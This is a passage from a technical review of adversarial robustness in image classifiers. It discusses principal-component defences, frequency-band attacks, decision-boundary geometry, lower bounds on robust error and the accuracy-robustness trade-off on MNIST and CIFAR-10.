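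These experiments support the mechanism on MNIST, where standard training gives faint components large weights and an attacker exploits them. But MNIST is an easy case for this defence. Removing 704 of the 784 components lowered the SVM's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so those components added hardly any useful information. On CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert's standard network needed far more components to stay accurate, including the middle ones, where attacks seem to concentrate.

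The success rate also depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. Perturbations of length 0.5 fooled the original SVM on 99% of images. When Bhagoji and colleagues applied the same perturbations to the SVM with 80 components, only 2% succeeded, because the projection removed most of each perturbation. An attacker who designed new perturbations for this SVM succeeded on 20%.

Jetley and colleagues found the same problem on ImageNet. They shrank images from 227 to 100 pixels on a side and enlarged them again before passing them to AlexNet, an early deep network. Perturbations designed for the original network had changed its classification of every image, but after the resizing they did so for only 42%. Accuracy fell from 58% to 48%. Most of the apparent gain in robustness disappeared when they lengthened the same perturbations. At five times the original length, the perturbations succeeded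 on 75% of images, and at ten times on 88%, although they were still only about 1.5% as long as the images. Attacks designed for the directions that remained after resizing were as effective as before.

They argue that this has to happen whenever a defence removes some directions and leaves the network's response to the others unchanged. Bhagoji and colleagues retrained each classifier on the projected images, which did change that response, and this may explain why part of their gain survived an informed attacker. Haldar and colleagues nevertheless observe that reducing the number of dimensions has not made classifiers as robust as expected in practice, and they attribute this to slow convergence along the remaining low-variance directions.

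In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) replaced ordinary principal components with sparse ones, each of which depends on only a few pixels. They report that on MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a small neural network lost accuracy more slowly under strong attacks when it used the sparse components.

Their analysis of linear classifiers helps to explain why. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the components and u the classifier's weights on them, so that the score is u·Wx. An ℓ∞ adversary can lower this score by at most

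ε‖Wᵀu‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. A component of length one that spreads evenly over all 784 pixels has entries of 1/28, which sum to 28. If it covers only 16 pixels, the entries are 1/4 and sum to 4, so the adversary has a seventh of the influence.

Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity also helps against ℓ2 adversaries, but there is less mathematical reason to expect this. Components have length one in both methods, so an ℓ2 adversary can shift the position along any single component by ε, whether or not it is sparse. The result is also weak evidence about low magnitude. Ordinary principal components capture the most variance possible for a given number of directions, so the sparse ones can't capture more. If the sparse ones are more robust, it is probably because they use fewer pixels.

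### Is low magnitude the same as high spatial frequency?

The low-variance principal components of photographs are mostly fine patterns, and many researchers have described adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. But a direction can have low variance without being a fine pattern. For example, the pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are black in every training example, so the images don't vary at all along the direction of a uniform grey frame around the digit, even though that frame is a broad, simple pattern.

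In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained separate networks on ImageNet images reduced to a narrow band of frequencies. They also attacked an ordinary network with perturbations aimed at one band at a time. The ordinary network reached 73.2% accuracy without filtering or attack.

| Frequency band (low to high) | Accuracy of a network trained and tested on this band | Accuracy of the ordinary network under attack in this band |
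|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 58.6% | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | 59.3% | 4.8% |
| 45–60 | 59.5% | 5.1% |
| 75–90 | 57.6% | 3.0% |
| 105–120 | 52.8% | 6.8% |

Every band contains enough information to classify more than half of the images, and attacks in every band do great damage. The lowest band appears to be the most resistant, but it also has the fewest frequencies for the adversary to perturb. Frequencies are positions on a two-dimensional grid, and the band from 75 to 90 covers about eleven times as much of that grid as the band from 0 to 15. The bands are also imperfectly separated, because one step of the attack lets some of the perturbation into other frequencies.

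Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained without fine detail was less robust than an ordinary one, whereas it should have been more robust if fine detail caused the vulnerability. This network, trained only on frequencies from 0 to 15, had 0.3% accuracy under attacks in that band, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The ordinary network may do better because it can still use higher frequencies when an attack disturbs the low ones. Almost all the retrained networks scored close to zero under attack, so a smaller attack budget might have revealed differences between them.

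A 2021 study by Maiya and colleagues found that the frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the dataset, with no general concentration in high or low frequencies. We would expect this if attacks follow the signals a network has learned, since different datasets have useful signals at different scales. However, Zhang and colleagues list several studies in which adversarial training made networks favour lower frequencies. High frequencies may therefore be less robust on average in photographs, but a frequency cutoff is a poor substitute for measuring a signal's magnitude.

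### Other geometric explanations

Several researchers explain adversarial examples by the position and shape of decision boundaries, and some of these explanations work even if low-magnitude directions don't help predict the class. The clearest example is Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. If a boundary tilts towards a low-variance direction that isn't predictive, the attack still runs along that direction, but deleting the direction doesn't reduce accuracy. Tilting could also produce adversarial examples like Nakkiran's, which contained nothing for another network to learn.

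The MNIST results fit this account quite well. Bhagoji and colleagues' neural network reached 97.4% accuracy with 60 components and 97.5% with all 784, so the other 724 added only 0.1 percentage points. But the deleted components may still have been informative, because they may have repeated information in the remaining ones, as components 513 to 3072 seem to do on CIFAR-10. The same network can tilt towards useless directions and learn from useful ones, and we cannot distinguish the two from the direction of an attack.

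David Stutz and colleagues divided adversarial examples by whether they remain plausible images. Researchers often picture the natural images of a class as a thin curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Stutz and colleagues approximated this surface with generative models, which learn to produce new images similar to the training data. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* summarises their finding that most adversarial examples leave the manifold of their class, for instance by changing the border pixels of a digit that are black in every training image. Some stayed on the manifold, and Stutz and colleagues regard these as ordinary generalisation errors, because a similar image could appear in a test set.

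Adversarial examples on the manifold are a problem for any explanation based only on low magnitude, since they use the kinds of variation found in real images. They also suggest that robustness to such variation is a different property from ordinary adversarial robustness. The thesis offers some evidence for this from eight groups of trained networks. It measured the average distance from training images to the decision boundary, both in all directions and only along the few components with the highest variance. Within a group, networks with a larger restricted distance tended to have higher test accuracy, with an average rank correlation of 0.66. The correlation was only 0.19 for the unrestricted distance, which corresponds to ordinary adversarial robustness.

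High-variance components are a crude approximation of a curved manifold, and the restricted measure worked poorly for one group of networks. Even so, the difference between the correlations is large. A network can classify new photographs well while its decision boundary is very close to them in directions where photographs vary little.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many such directions surround an image. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer, then for the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on. In a standard network, the perturbations became noticeable only after about the fiftieth direction. Random mixtures of these directions mostly reached the boundary at similar distances. So there is a large region near each image where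 the answer changes, and a defence that blocks a few directions leaves the attacker with dozens of others.

After adversarial training, the boundary was farther away and flatter. The training method affected both properties much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. In this network, perturbations were noticeable from about the twentieth direction. Paiton and colleagues did not sort the directions by the variance of the data, so their results are compatible with attacks through either faint or middle components.

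Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, go further and propose that the boundary is close everywhere because each class occupies far too much of image space. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all inputs, including meaningless ones, to which it assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and adjust it until the network is confident enough. They measure the dimension of the samples by the participation ratio,

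(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²,

where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal component. If all the variance is along one component, the ratio is 1, and if it is equal along all of them, the ratio is the number of components.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for the network and roughly 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch between networks and people exponential misalignment, because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

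The measured participation ratio depends partly on the noise from which sampling starts. Uniform random noise varies equally along every component, so its ratio would be close to 3,072 given enough samples. If slight adjustments are enough to make the network confident, the finished samples will have nearly the same ratio. The test on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, supports this, because the ratio for a string of meaningless letters was indistinguishable from the ratio for real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The measurements show that networks confidently classify vast numbers of images that people would call noise, but the exact dimension may reveal little about how a network represents a class.

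The low figure for natural images also depends on how the ratio weighs variance. The late, low-variance components of CIFAR-10 hardly affect the ratio, no matter how useful they are to a standard network. A dimension of 10 therefore describes the directions in which images vary strongly and leaves out the faint signals whose role is in dispute.

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model in which a class fills a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid's surface is about

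(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the squared distance drops from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one of full dimension. The distance itself therefore falls from about 22 to 7. This is a large reduction, but 7 is still 50 times the ℓ2 budget of 0.14. High dimension alone does not bring the classes close enough together for adversarial examples of the usual size, and the model uses random points where an attack starts from a photograph.

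Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and reported that those with lower-dimensional manifolds had higher robust accuracy. Adversarial training may cause both, so the correlation doesn't show that a smaller dimension produces robustness. The confidence threshold may also exaggerate the correlation. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60–70% to the correct class of a test image, whereas standard networks often assign more than 95%. Inputs that reach the 90% threshold are therefore unusually extreme for a robust network but fairly ordinary for a standard one. Even the most robust of the 18 networks had manifolds of far higher dimension than natural images.

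## Why can a robust classifier not use low-magnitude directions?

Attack measurements apply only to the networks attacked, so a different network might use the same low-magnitude directions without becoming vulnerable. Whether that is possible depends on the distance between images, which limits every classifier regardless of architecture or training.

### Images that an adversary can make identical

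Suppose a classifier uses only the projection of each image onto some subspace, such as the span of the last 1,024 principal components of CIFAR-10. Take a frog and a truck whose projections, x and x′, are at most 2ε apart. The midpoint (x + x′)/2 is at most ε from each, so an adversary can move either projection to it. The classifier assigns a single label to the midpoint, and that label is wrong for the frog or the truck, so no classifier that uses only this subspace can be robust on both.

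In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) extended the argument from one pair of images to a whole dataset. If we can pair images from one class with images from the other so that the two images in each pair are within 2ε of each other and no image appears twice, an adversary can make any classifier fail on at least one image per pair. They proved that for two equally common classes, the pairing with the most pairs gives exactly the lowest adversarial error any classifier can reach.

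For whole CIFAR-10 images, this limit has no effect at the usual budgets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) reports that any two training images of different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value. Two ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, one to each image, can close a gap of only about 0.06. The classes are also well separated in ℓ2 distance. A 1-Lipschitz network given only the first 16 components reached a certified robust accuracy of 97% on the training images. This is possible only if nearly all images of different classes are more than 0.28 apart along those 16 directions alone.

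Along the faint components, images are much closer together. We can estimate the distances from the variance shares that Prach and Lampert reported and the spread of the pixel values. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.2470, 0.2435 and 0.2616 for the red, green and blue values of the training images. These agree with the earlier estimate of about 190 for the total variance. The average squared distance between two independently chosen images is twice the variance, so

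typical distance = √(2 × share of variance × 190).

| Components | Share of variance | Typical distance between two images | Distance divided by 2ε = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 19.5 | 69 |
| 1–16 | 72% | 16.5 | 59 |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 2.8 | 10 |
| 2049–3072 | 0.02% | 0.28 | 1 |

In the last 1,024 components, a typical pair of images is almost exactly 2ε apart. This estimate uses a rounded variance share, so the typical distance could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.31, but a large share of pairs must still be close enough for the midpoint argument to apply. If nearly every image can be paired with one that close from another class, robust accuracy cannot be much above 50%.

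A stricter limit applies to images with little fine detail. An adversary can move any image within 0.14 of the average image to that average, where the classifier gives the same answer for all ten classes. The typical distance from the average is about 0.19 in these components, so images with less fine detail than usual should be close enough to move there. Some failure is therefore unavoidable here, although these estimates don't require accuracy as low as the certified 0% that Prach and Lampert measured.

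In components 513 to 3072, the distance between two images is typically ten times the largest distance an adversary could close. Yang and colleagues proved that if all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands perturbations of size r. This classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest possible example. If CIFAR-10's training images are as well separated in these components as the typical distance suggests, a robust classifier for them exists. The 9% that the 1-Lipschitz network reached on them would then be due to that network and its training.

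Prach and Lampert argue that a subspace with so little variance cannot support robust classification. The variance alone justifies this conclusion for the last 1,024 components, but not for all 2,560 after the 512th. Even so, a large distance between images doesn't make the classes easy to separate robustly. Most of the 2.8 distance may come from details specific to each photograph, such as the texture of a lawn. A classifier that memorised those details could be robust on its training images and still fail on new ones.

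### The cost of a large weight

The worst ℓ2 perturbation of size ε lowers a linear classifier's margin y w·x by ε‖w‖, so larger weights let an adversary do more damage. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the class means are ±1 on A and ±0.05 on B, the low-magnitude direction, so adding 1 to the average margin takes a weight of 1 on A or 20 on B. At ε = 0.141, a classifier that uses only A loses 0.14 of its margin under attack, while one that uses only B loses 2.8, more than the 1 it gained.

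Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give the best robust classifier for two Gaussian classes, simplifying a result from the 2019 paper by Bhagoji and colleagues. Consider an adversary who shifts every image of class +1 by −z and every image of class −1 by +z. The shifted images again form two Gaussian classes, now with means ±(μ − z), and the most accurate classifier for them has weights

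w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z).

The most damaging z within the budget brings the two means closest together relative to the spread of the data. No classifier, linear or not, can do better against that shift than this linear classifier. By the theorem, it does equally well against every adversary with the same budget, so it is the best robust classifier.

With independent coordinates and an ℓ2 budget smaller than the length of μ, solving for z gives

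wᵢ = μᵢ / (sᵢ² + c), where c‖w‖ = ε.

The standard formula was wᵢ = μᵢ/sᵢ². The robust classifier adds the same constant c to every variance, which barely changes the weight along a direction with a large variance but greatly reduces it along one with a small variance. At ε = 0.141, c is 0.152. A's variance increases from 1 to 1.152, while B's increases from 0.0004 to 0.1526, about 380 times its original value.

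| Budget ε | Weight on B relative to A | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy using A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 84.1% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 83.9% |
| 0.03 | 50 | 99.3% | 92.1% | 83.4% |
| 0.05 | 3.9 | 88.3% | 83.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.141 | 0.38 | 84.6% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 84.3% | 69.2% | 69.1% |

B remains useful while the budget is well below B's class signal of 0.05. At a budget of 0.03, the robust classifier still gives B fifty times the weight of A. Once the budget reaches 0.05, B adds only one percentage point to robust accuracy, and at 0.141 it adds 0.2 points. The robust classifier's ordinary accuracy is then 84.6%, 15 points below the standard optimum of 99.6%.

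The most damaging shift at ε = 0.141 moves the class means by 0.132 along A and by 0.050 along B, which leaves 87% of A's signal but less than 0.3% of B's. The best weight on B is still above zero because a small weight barely increases how far an attack can move the classifier's score. That distance is proportional to the length of the weight vector. If A has weight 1 and B has weight w, the length is √(1 + w²), or about 1 + w²/2 when w is small. The benefit of using B therefore grows in proportion to w, while the attack's extra effect grows with w². A robust classifier can give a faint direction a small weight, but not the weight that made it so useful for ordinary accuracy.

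Spreading the signal over many low-magnitude directions doesn't necessarily protect it from an adversary. In an earlier illustration, 1,024 components, each with a class signal of 0.00006, together raised accuracy to about 63%. Their combined class signal has a length of 0.00006 × √1024, or about 0.002. An adversary with a budget of 0.141 can erase it using just over 1% of that budget.

### Robust training as a change in the learned covariance

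The theorem describes the best possible classifier, while Ilyas and colleagues analysed what a simple form of robust training learns. In their model, training fits a mean and a covariance matrix to each class by maximum likelihood, and the classifier computes its weights from them. Robust training fits the same quantities to images that an adversary has perturbed to make them as improbable as possible. They proved that the learned mean μ stays correct but the learned covariance changes to

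Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and λ decreases as the budget grows. The identity matrix describes data with equal variance in every direction, so robust training makes the data look more evenly spread than it is. With independent coordinates, the formula simplifies to

learned standard deviation = ½(sᵢ + √(sᵢ² + 4/λ)).

For the two-coordinate example at ε = 0.141, the learned standard deviation rises only from 1 to 1.02 along A but from 0.02 to 0.16 along B. The weight on B relative to A falls from 125 to about 2. These numbers are only an illustration, because Ilyas and colleagues proved the formula for sufficiently small budgets and used an approximation that limits the adversary's average perturbation. The approximation becomes exact only as the number of dimensions grows.

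A relative weight of 2 is higher than the best value of 0.38 and gives a robust accuracy of 78.2%, slightly worse than ignoring B altogether. The weights differ because the adversary in this model makes an image improbable for its own class, usually by pushing it further from the class mean, and need not move it towards the other class. The model therefore shows why robust training reduces the weight of low-variance directions, but it doesn't give the most robust classifier.

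Ilyas and colleagues also derived a formula for the loss that an adversary adds to a standard classifier. For a fixed total variance, this added loss is smallest when the variance is equal in every direction. They interpret vulnerability as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Relative to the spread of the data, a change of 0.05 along B is very large, at two and a half standard deviations, but it has the same ℓ2 norm as a change of 0.05 along A.

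Robust training also brings a linear classifier's weights closer to the direction from one class mean to the other. Ilyas and colleagues proved this for the worst possible position of the means. In the two-coordinate example, the angle between the weights and μ is about 87 degrees for the standard optimum and 18 degrees for the robust one.

### How the norm decides which signals are faint

Without this mismatch, the weights would not need to change. Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) considered an adversary whose budget follows the shape of the data, allowing larger changes in directions where the data varies more. Against this adversary, the same classifier is best at every budget. In the two-coordinate example, the adversary could move an image only one fiftieth as far along B as along A, and the best relative weight would stay at 125. Whether B counts as non-robust therefore depends on the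 limit we choose for the adversary as well as on the images.

A sum of non-robust features can be robust, because an adversary with an ℓ2 budget has to divide a fixed length among all the directions it changes. A perturbation of length 0.14 can reverse a class signal of 0.1 along any single direction. But if 100 perpendicular directions each have a signal of 0.1, their combined signal has length 0.1 × √100 = 1, and the same perturbation can reduce it by only 14%.

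A robust network could therefore still benefit from combining signals of about 0.1, the size considered earlier, along components 17 to 512 of CIFAR-10. The last 1,024 components offer much less room for this, because an image typically lies only 0.19 from the average image when measured along all of them together.

An ℓ∞ adversary can shift every coordinate by the full ε. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) shows that this lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁, whereas an ℓ2 adversary lowers it by ε‖w‖₂. If the coordinates are independent, the most damaging shift reduces each coordinate's class signal by ε, or to zero if the signal is smaller than ε. The best robust classifier therefore gives zero weight to every coordinate whose signal the adversary can reduce to zero.

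Dan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two datasets in d dimensions, both with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. One has a class signal of 6 in only one coordinate, and the other has a signal of 6/√d in every coordinate. The class means are equally far apart in ℓ2 distance, so the best standard classifier is almost perfect on both datasets. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 6/√d, which is 0.11 for d = 3,072, erases the signal that is spread across all coordinates, and no classifier can then beat guessing. The same adversary only reduces the concentrated signal from 6 to 6 − 6/√d. An ℓ2 adversary would need a budget of 6 to erase either signal.

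A signal can also be faint under one of the two standard CIFAR-10 budgets but not the other. Suppose two classes differ by ±0.03 in each of the 3,072 values. The ℓ2 length of this signal is about 1.66, nearly twelve times the budget of 36/255, but an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 8/255 can erase all of it. If the classes instead differ by ±0.1 in a single value, the ℓ2 adversary can erase the signal and the ℓ∞ adversary cannot. In the two-coordinate example, an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 8/255 would reduce coordinate B's signal from 0.05 to about 0.019, and the best weight on B would still be 48 times that on A.

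Low variance along a principal component is therefore evidence about ℓ2 robustness. It is less direct evidence about ℓ∞ robustness, because a signal can have a large ℓ2 magnitude and still be small in every pixel.

### Do adversarially trained networks drop faint features?

These calculations predict that robust training should make a network stop relying on features the adversary can erase. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested this on artificial data in which every feature's magnitude was known. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis had earlier linked superposition to adversarial examples and found that adversarial training reduces it.

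The network compresses 100 input features, most of which are zero in any given input, into 20 numbers and tries to reconstruct the original 100. Each feature has its own column of weights, and Elimadi counted a feature as dropped if its column's length fell below 0.01. In the main experiment, Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. He trained one network on unaltered inputs and another on an equal mixture of unaltered and adversarial ones. The adversarial perturbations had an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is at least five times the value of an active non-robust feature but well below that of an active robust one.

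He repeated the comparison at four levels of sparsity, with each feature active between 10% and 22% of the time. At every level, the adversarially trained network dropped all 70 non-robust features and no others. At the two sparsest levels, the network with standard training dropped none, so it had enough capacity to represent all 100.

The result agrees with the prediction, but faint features matter less in this task than they can in classification. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, so ignoring a feature multiplied by 0.2 adds 1/900 as much to the loss as ignoring one multiplied by 6. In classification, a faint feature can be the best predictor available, as coordinate B was. The inputs here have no class labels, so the experiment doesn't test whether adversarial training makes a network stop using a faint feature that is needed for accurate classification.

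Low magnitude also can't explain everything Elimadi observed. In a preliminary experiment, all 100 features had the same range of values, but the adversarially trained network dropped more of them than the standard one at every sparsity level. He suggests that overlap between features also makes them more harmful to keep when the network is under attack. But his printed formula for overlap compares the 20 compressed dimensions with each other instead of the 100 features, so his evidence about overlap is hard to interpret.

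The attack was also weak, with only one gradient step, and using only magnitudes of 6 and 0.2 leaves out the intermediate ones that matter most on CIFAR-10. Elimadi describes the setting as an approximation and proposes using sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate a network's activations into individual features, to look for the same effect in real networks.

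## Does losing these directions make the task harder?

A robust classifier cannot use some of the signals that an ordinary classifier can. Prach and Lampert conclude that classifying CIFAR-10 images robustly is therefore strictly harder, and that this explains why it takes more data. Whether they are right depends on what "harder" means.

In one sense, the claim is true by definition, because a classifier's robust accuracy can't exceed its accuracy on unaltered images. The adversary may choose to change nothing, so a classifier that is right under every allowed perturbation is also right on the unaltered image. But this compares two accuracies of the same classifier, so it doesn't imply that training for robustness lowers accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unaltered digits when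 they trained networks on small subsets of MNIST.

A stronger claim is that the best robust classifier is less accurate than the best ordinary one even with unlimited data. In the two-coordinate Gaussian example, the best robust classifier for a budget of 0.141 was 84.6% accurate, while the best ordinary one was 99.6% accurate. This gap in accuracy depends only on the data distribution and the budget, so more training examples can't reduce it.

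It is also possible that an accurate and robust classifier exists but takes far more training examples to find than one that is merely accurate. The number of examples needed to reach a given performance is called the task's sample complexity. If high sample complexity is why robust classifiers do badly, more data should help.

### A task with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

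x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise;
x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent Gaussian values with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With p = 0.95, the strong feature alone gives an accuracy of 95%. Each weak feature is hardly better than guessing if η is small. But the average of all d weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(η√d). This probability is 99.9% when η = 3/√d, which is about 0.054 for a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 values.

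An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 2η, or 0.108, can shift every weak feature by −2ηy. This changes their mean from ηy to −ηy, so they have exactly the same distribution as the weak features of the other class. The strong feature keeps its sign because reversing it would take a shift of more than 1.

The theorem concerns any classifier whose accuracy is at least 1 − δ, where δ now stands for an error rate and not for a perturbation. Against an adversary with a budget of at least 2η,

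robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p).

To prove it, let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong, both averaged over the two labels. The overall error rate is

p·a + (1 − p)·b ≤ δ.

Now take an example of class +1 whose strong feature is right. After the attack, it has x₁ = +1 and the weak features of class −1. It looks just like an unaltered example of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. On such examples the classifier returns +1 only when it makes a mistake, so it gets the attacked examples right at the rate b. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked examples with a wrong strong feature right at the rate a. So

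robust accuracy ≤ p·b + (1 − p)·a.

The first term equals p/(1 − p) times (1 − p)·b. Because p is at least one half, the second term is at most p/(1 − p) times p·a. Their sum is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the error rate, which proves the theorem.

For p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature.

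The 19% limit could not be much lower, because a classifier with 99% accuracy can nearly reach it. Suppose a classifier follows the strong feature on a random fifth of its inputs and the average of the weak ones on the rest. If that average is almost always right, the classifier's accuracy is about 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 100% = 99%. Under attack, it is right only when it follows the strong feature and that feature is right, which happens for 0.2 × 95% = 19% of inputs. The most accurate classifier for η = 3/√d combines all the features and reaches 99.95%. The theorem limits its robust accuracy to about 1%, and the attack described above leaves it with 0.6%.

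The result holds however much training data there is, because the proof doesn't involve a training set. It depends on p, which Tsipras and colleagues chose for illustration. If the strong feature were always right, a classifier could use it alone and have perfect standard and robust accuracy. The result also depends on the norm, because an ℓ2 adversary could reverse the strong feature with a smaller perturbation than it would need to reverse the weak ones. This kind of trade-off could explain a certified robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 only if the features that survive an attack were too unreliable for any classifier, even one with unlimited data, to identify many more than 62% of the images.

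Real networks lose accuracy as the training budget grows. Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 92.2% of the unaltered test images correctly after standard training. With adversarial training, accuracy on these images was 91.8% for an ℓ2 budget of 20/255, 88.4% for 80/255 and 75.8% for 320/255. A trade-off would produce this pattern, but so would having too little data to learn robust features well.

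They also tested the mechanism on a simple real task, telling 5s from 7s in MNIST with a linear classifier. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. They then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. This classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one, and adding more weakly correlated pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

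### Do accurate and robust image classifiers exist?

Small pixel changes rarely stop people from recognising a photograph. Prach and Lampert take human vision as proof that an accurate and robust classifier exists for many image tasks, since people also supply the labels that define the right answers. If so, the trade-off isn't the main reason networks do badly.

Tsipras and colleagues answer that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use brittle features that people ignore. A robust classifier might have to give up that advantage. They add that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, the accuracy of current networks may depend on non-robust features, and some of it may be lost when robust training removes them.

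Both points are reasonable, but the first implies at most a small unavoidable loss of accuracy. If people classify nearly all the images correctly, a robust classifier need not misclassify more than the few that they miss. The second point is about what current networks have learned, so it doesn't limit what a better-trained one could do. People don't learn to see from 50,000 photographs, though, so human vision doesn't show that a dataset of that size is enough to learn from.

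Yang and colleagues argue from distances between images. They measured how far each test image is from the nearest training image of a different class, using the ℓ∞ norm, and compared the smallest such distance with a typical budget:

| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
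| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

Before taking these minima, they excluded a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, such as a picture labeled once as a cat and once as a dog. In each row the distance is more than twice the budget, so by the theorem described earlier, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for these images. They conclude that the trade-off results from current training methods and is not intrinsic to image classification.

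They also trained networks on the training and test images together. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way reached 100% accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031. These figures are not valid test scores, because the purpose was only to show that an ordinary architecture can represent a function that is robust on nearly all 60,000 images.

The separation of a finite set of images is weaker evidence than it looks, because samples from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues are also well separated. If we draw 50,000 examples from that task with d = 3,072, any two with different labels will almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, while an adversary with a budget of 0.108 can close a gap of only 0.22. A large network could probably fit the whole sample robustly. But the theorem still applies, so a classifier with 99% accuracy on new examples has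 a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

In high dimensions, two random examples are far apart whether or not their labels differ. The trade-off in this task comes from the small difference between the class averages, 2η in each weak feature, while Yang and colleagues measured distances between individual images. They point out that the artificial classes overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and Gaussian values have no upper or lower limit. But no sample of realistic size would contain examples with different labels close enough together to reveal that overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets, not the full distribution, and that their results imply a perfect classifier for new images only if those images are representative.

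The behaviour of adversarially trained networks is better evidence against a necessary trade-off of this size. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network whose robust accuracy was about 93% on training images but only 44% on test images. Together with the evidence from human vision, this gap suggests that robust rules exist and that networks fail to learn them from the available examples. The gap alone is not enough to support that conclusion, because a network that memorised its training images could show the same gap even if attacked images were inherently ambiguous.

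### A task that takes exponentially more data to learn robustly

Prach and Lampert constructed a task for which this is provably the case. Their theorem states that for any number n of training examples, there is a family of two-class tasks with these properties:

1. For each task, a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists.
2. A simple learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% accuracy on each of them.
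3. Every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51% across the family.

The inputs have d coordinates, where d is log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. The first d − 1 coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, so together they pick one of the 2^(d−1) corners of a hypercube. A function φ assigns a label, +1 or −1, to every corner. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number t:

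x_d = t · φ(x₁, …, x_{d−1}).

The family contains one task for every possible labelling φ, so it has 2^(2^(d−1)) members. The adversary has an ℓ2 budget of at least t but less than 1.

The first property holds because a classifier can round each of the first d − 1 coordinates to +1 or −1 and then look up φ. No perturbation shorter than 1 can change the sign of any of these coordinates, so this classifier always recovers the right corner and label.

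For the second, the classifier only has to return the sign of x_d, which is always the label. An algorithm with this rule built in needs no training data. Without the rule, an algorithm can search for a coordinate whose sign matches the label in every training example. With 22 other coordinates and 20 training examples, the chance that any of them matches every label, or the opposite of every label, is about 0.004%.

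The proof of the third property uses a single attack, which sets x_d to zero. Every test example then consists of a corner and nothing else. If that corner occurred in the training set, the learner can remember its label. If it didn't, the training labels contain no information about it, because across the whole family half of the labellings that agree with the training set give this corner +1 and half give it −1. Any answer is therefore right half the time on average. At most n of the 2^(d−1) corners can occur in the training set, and so

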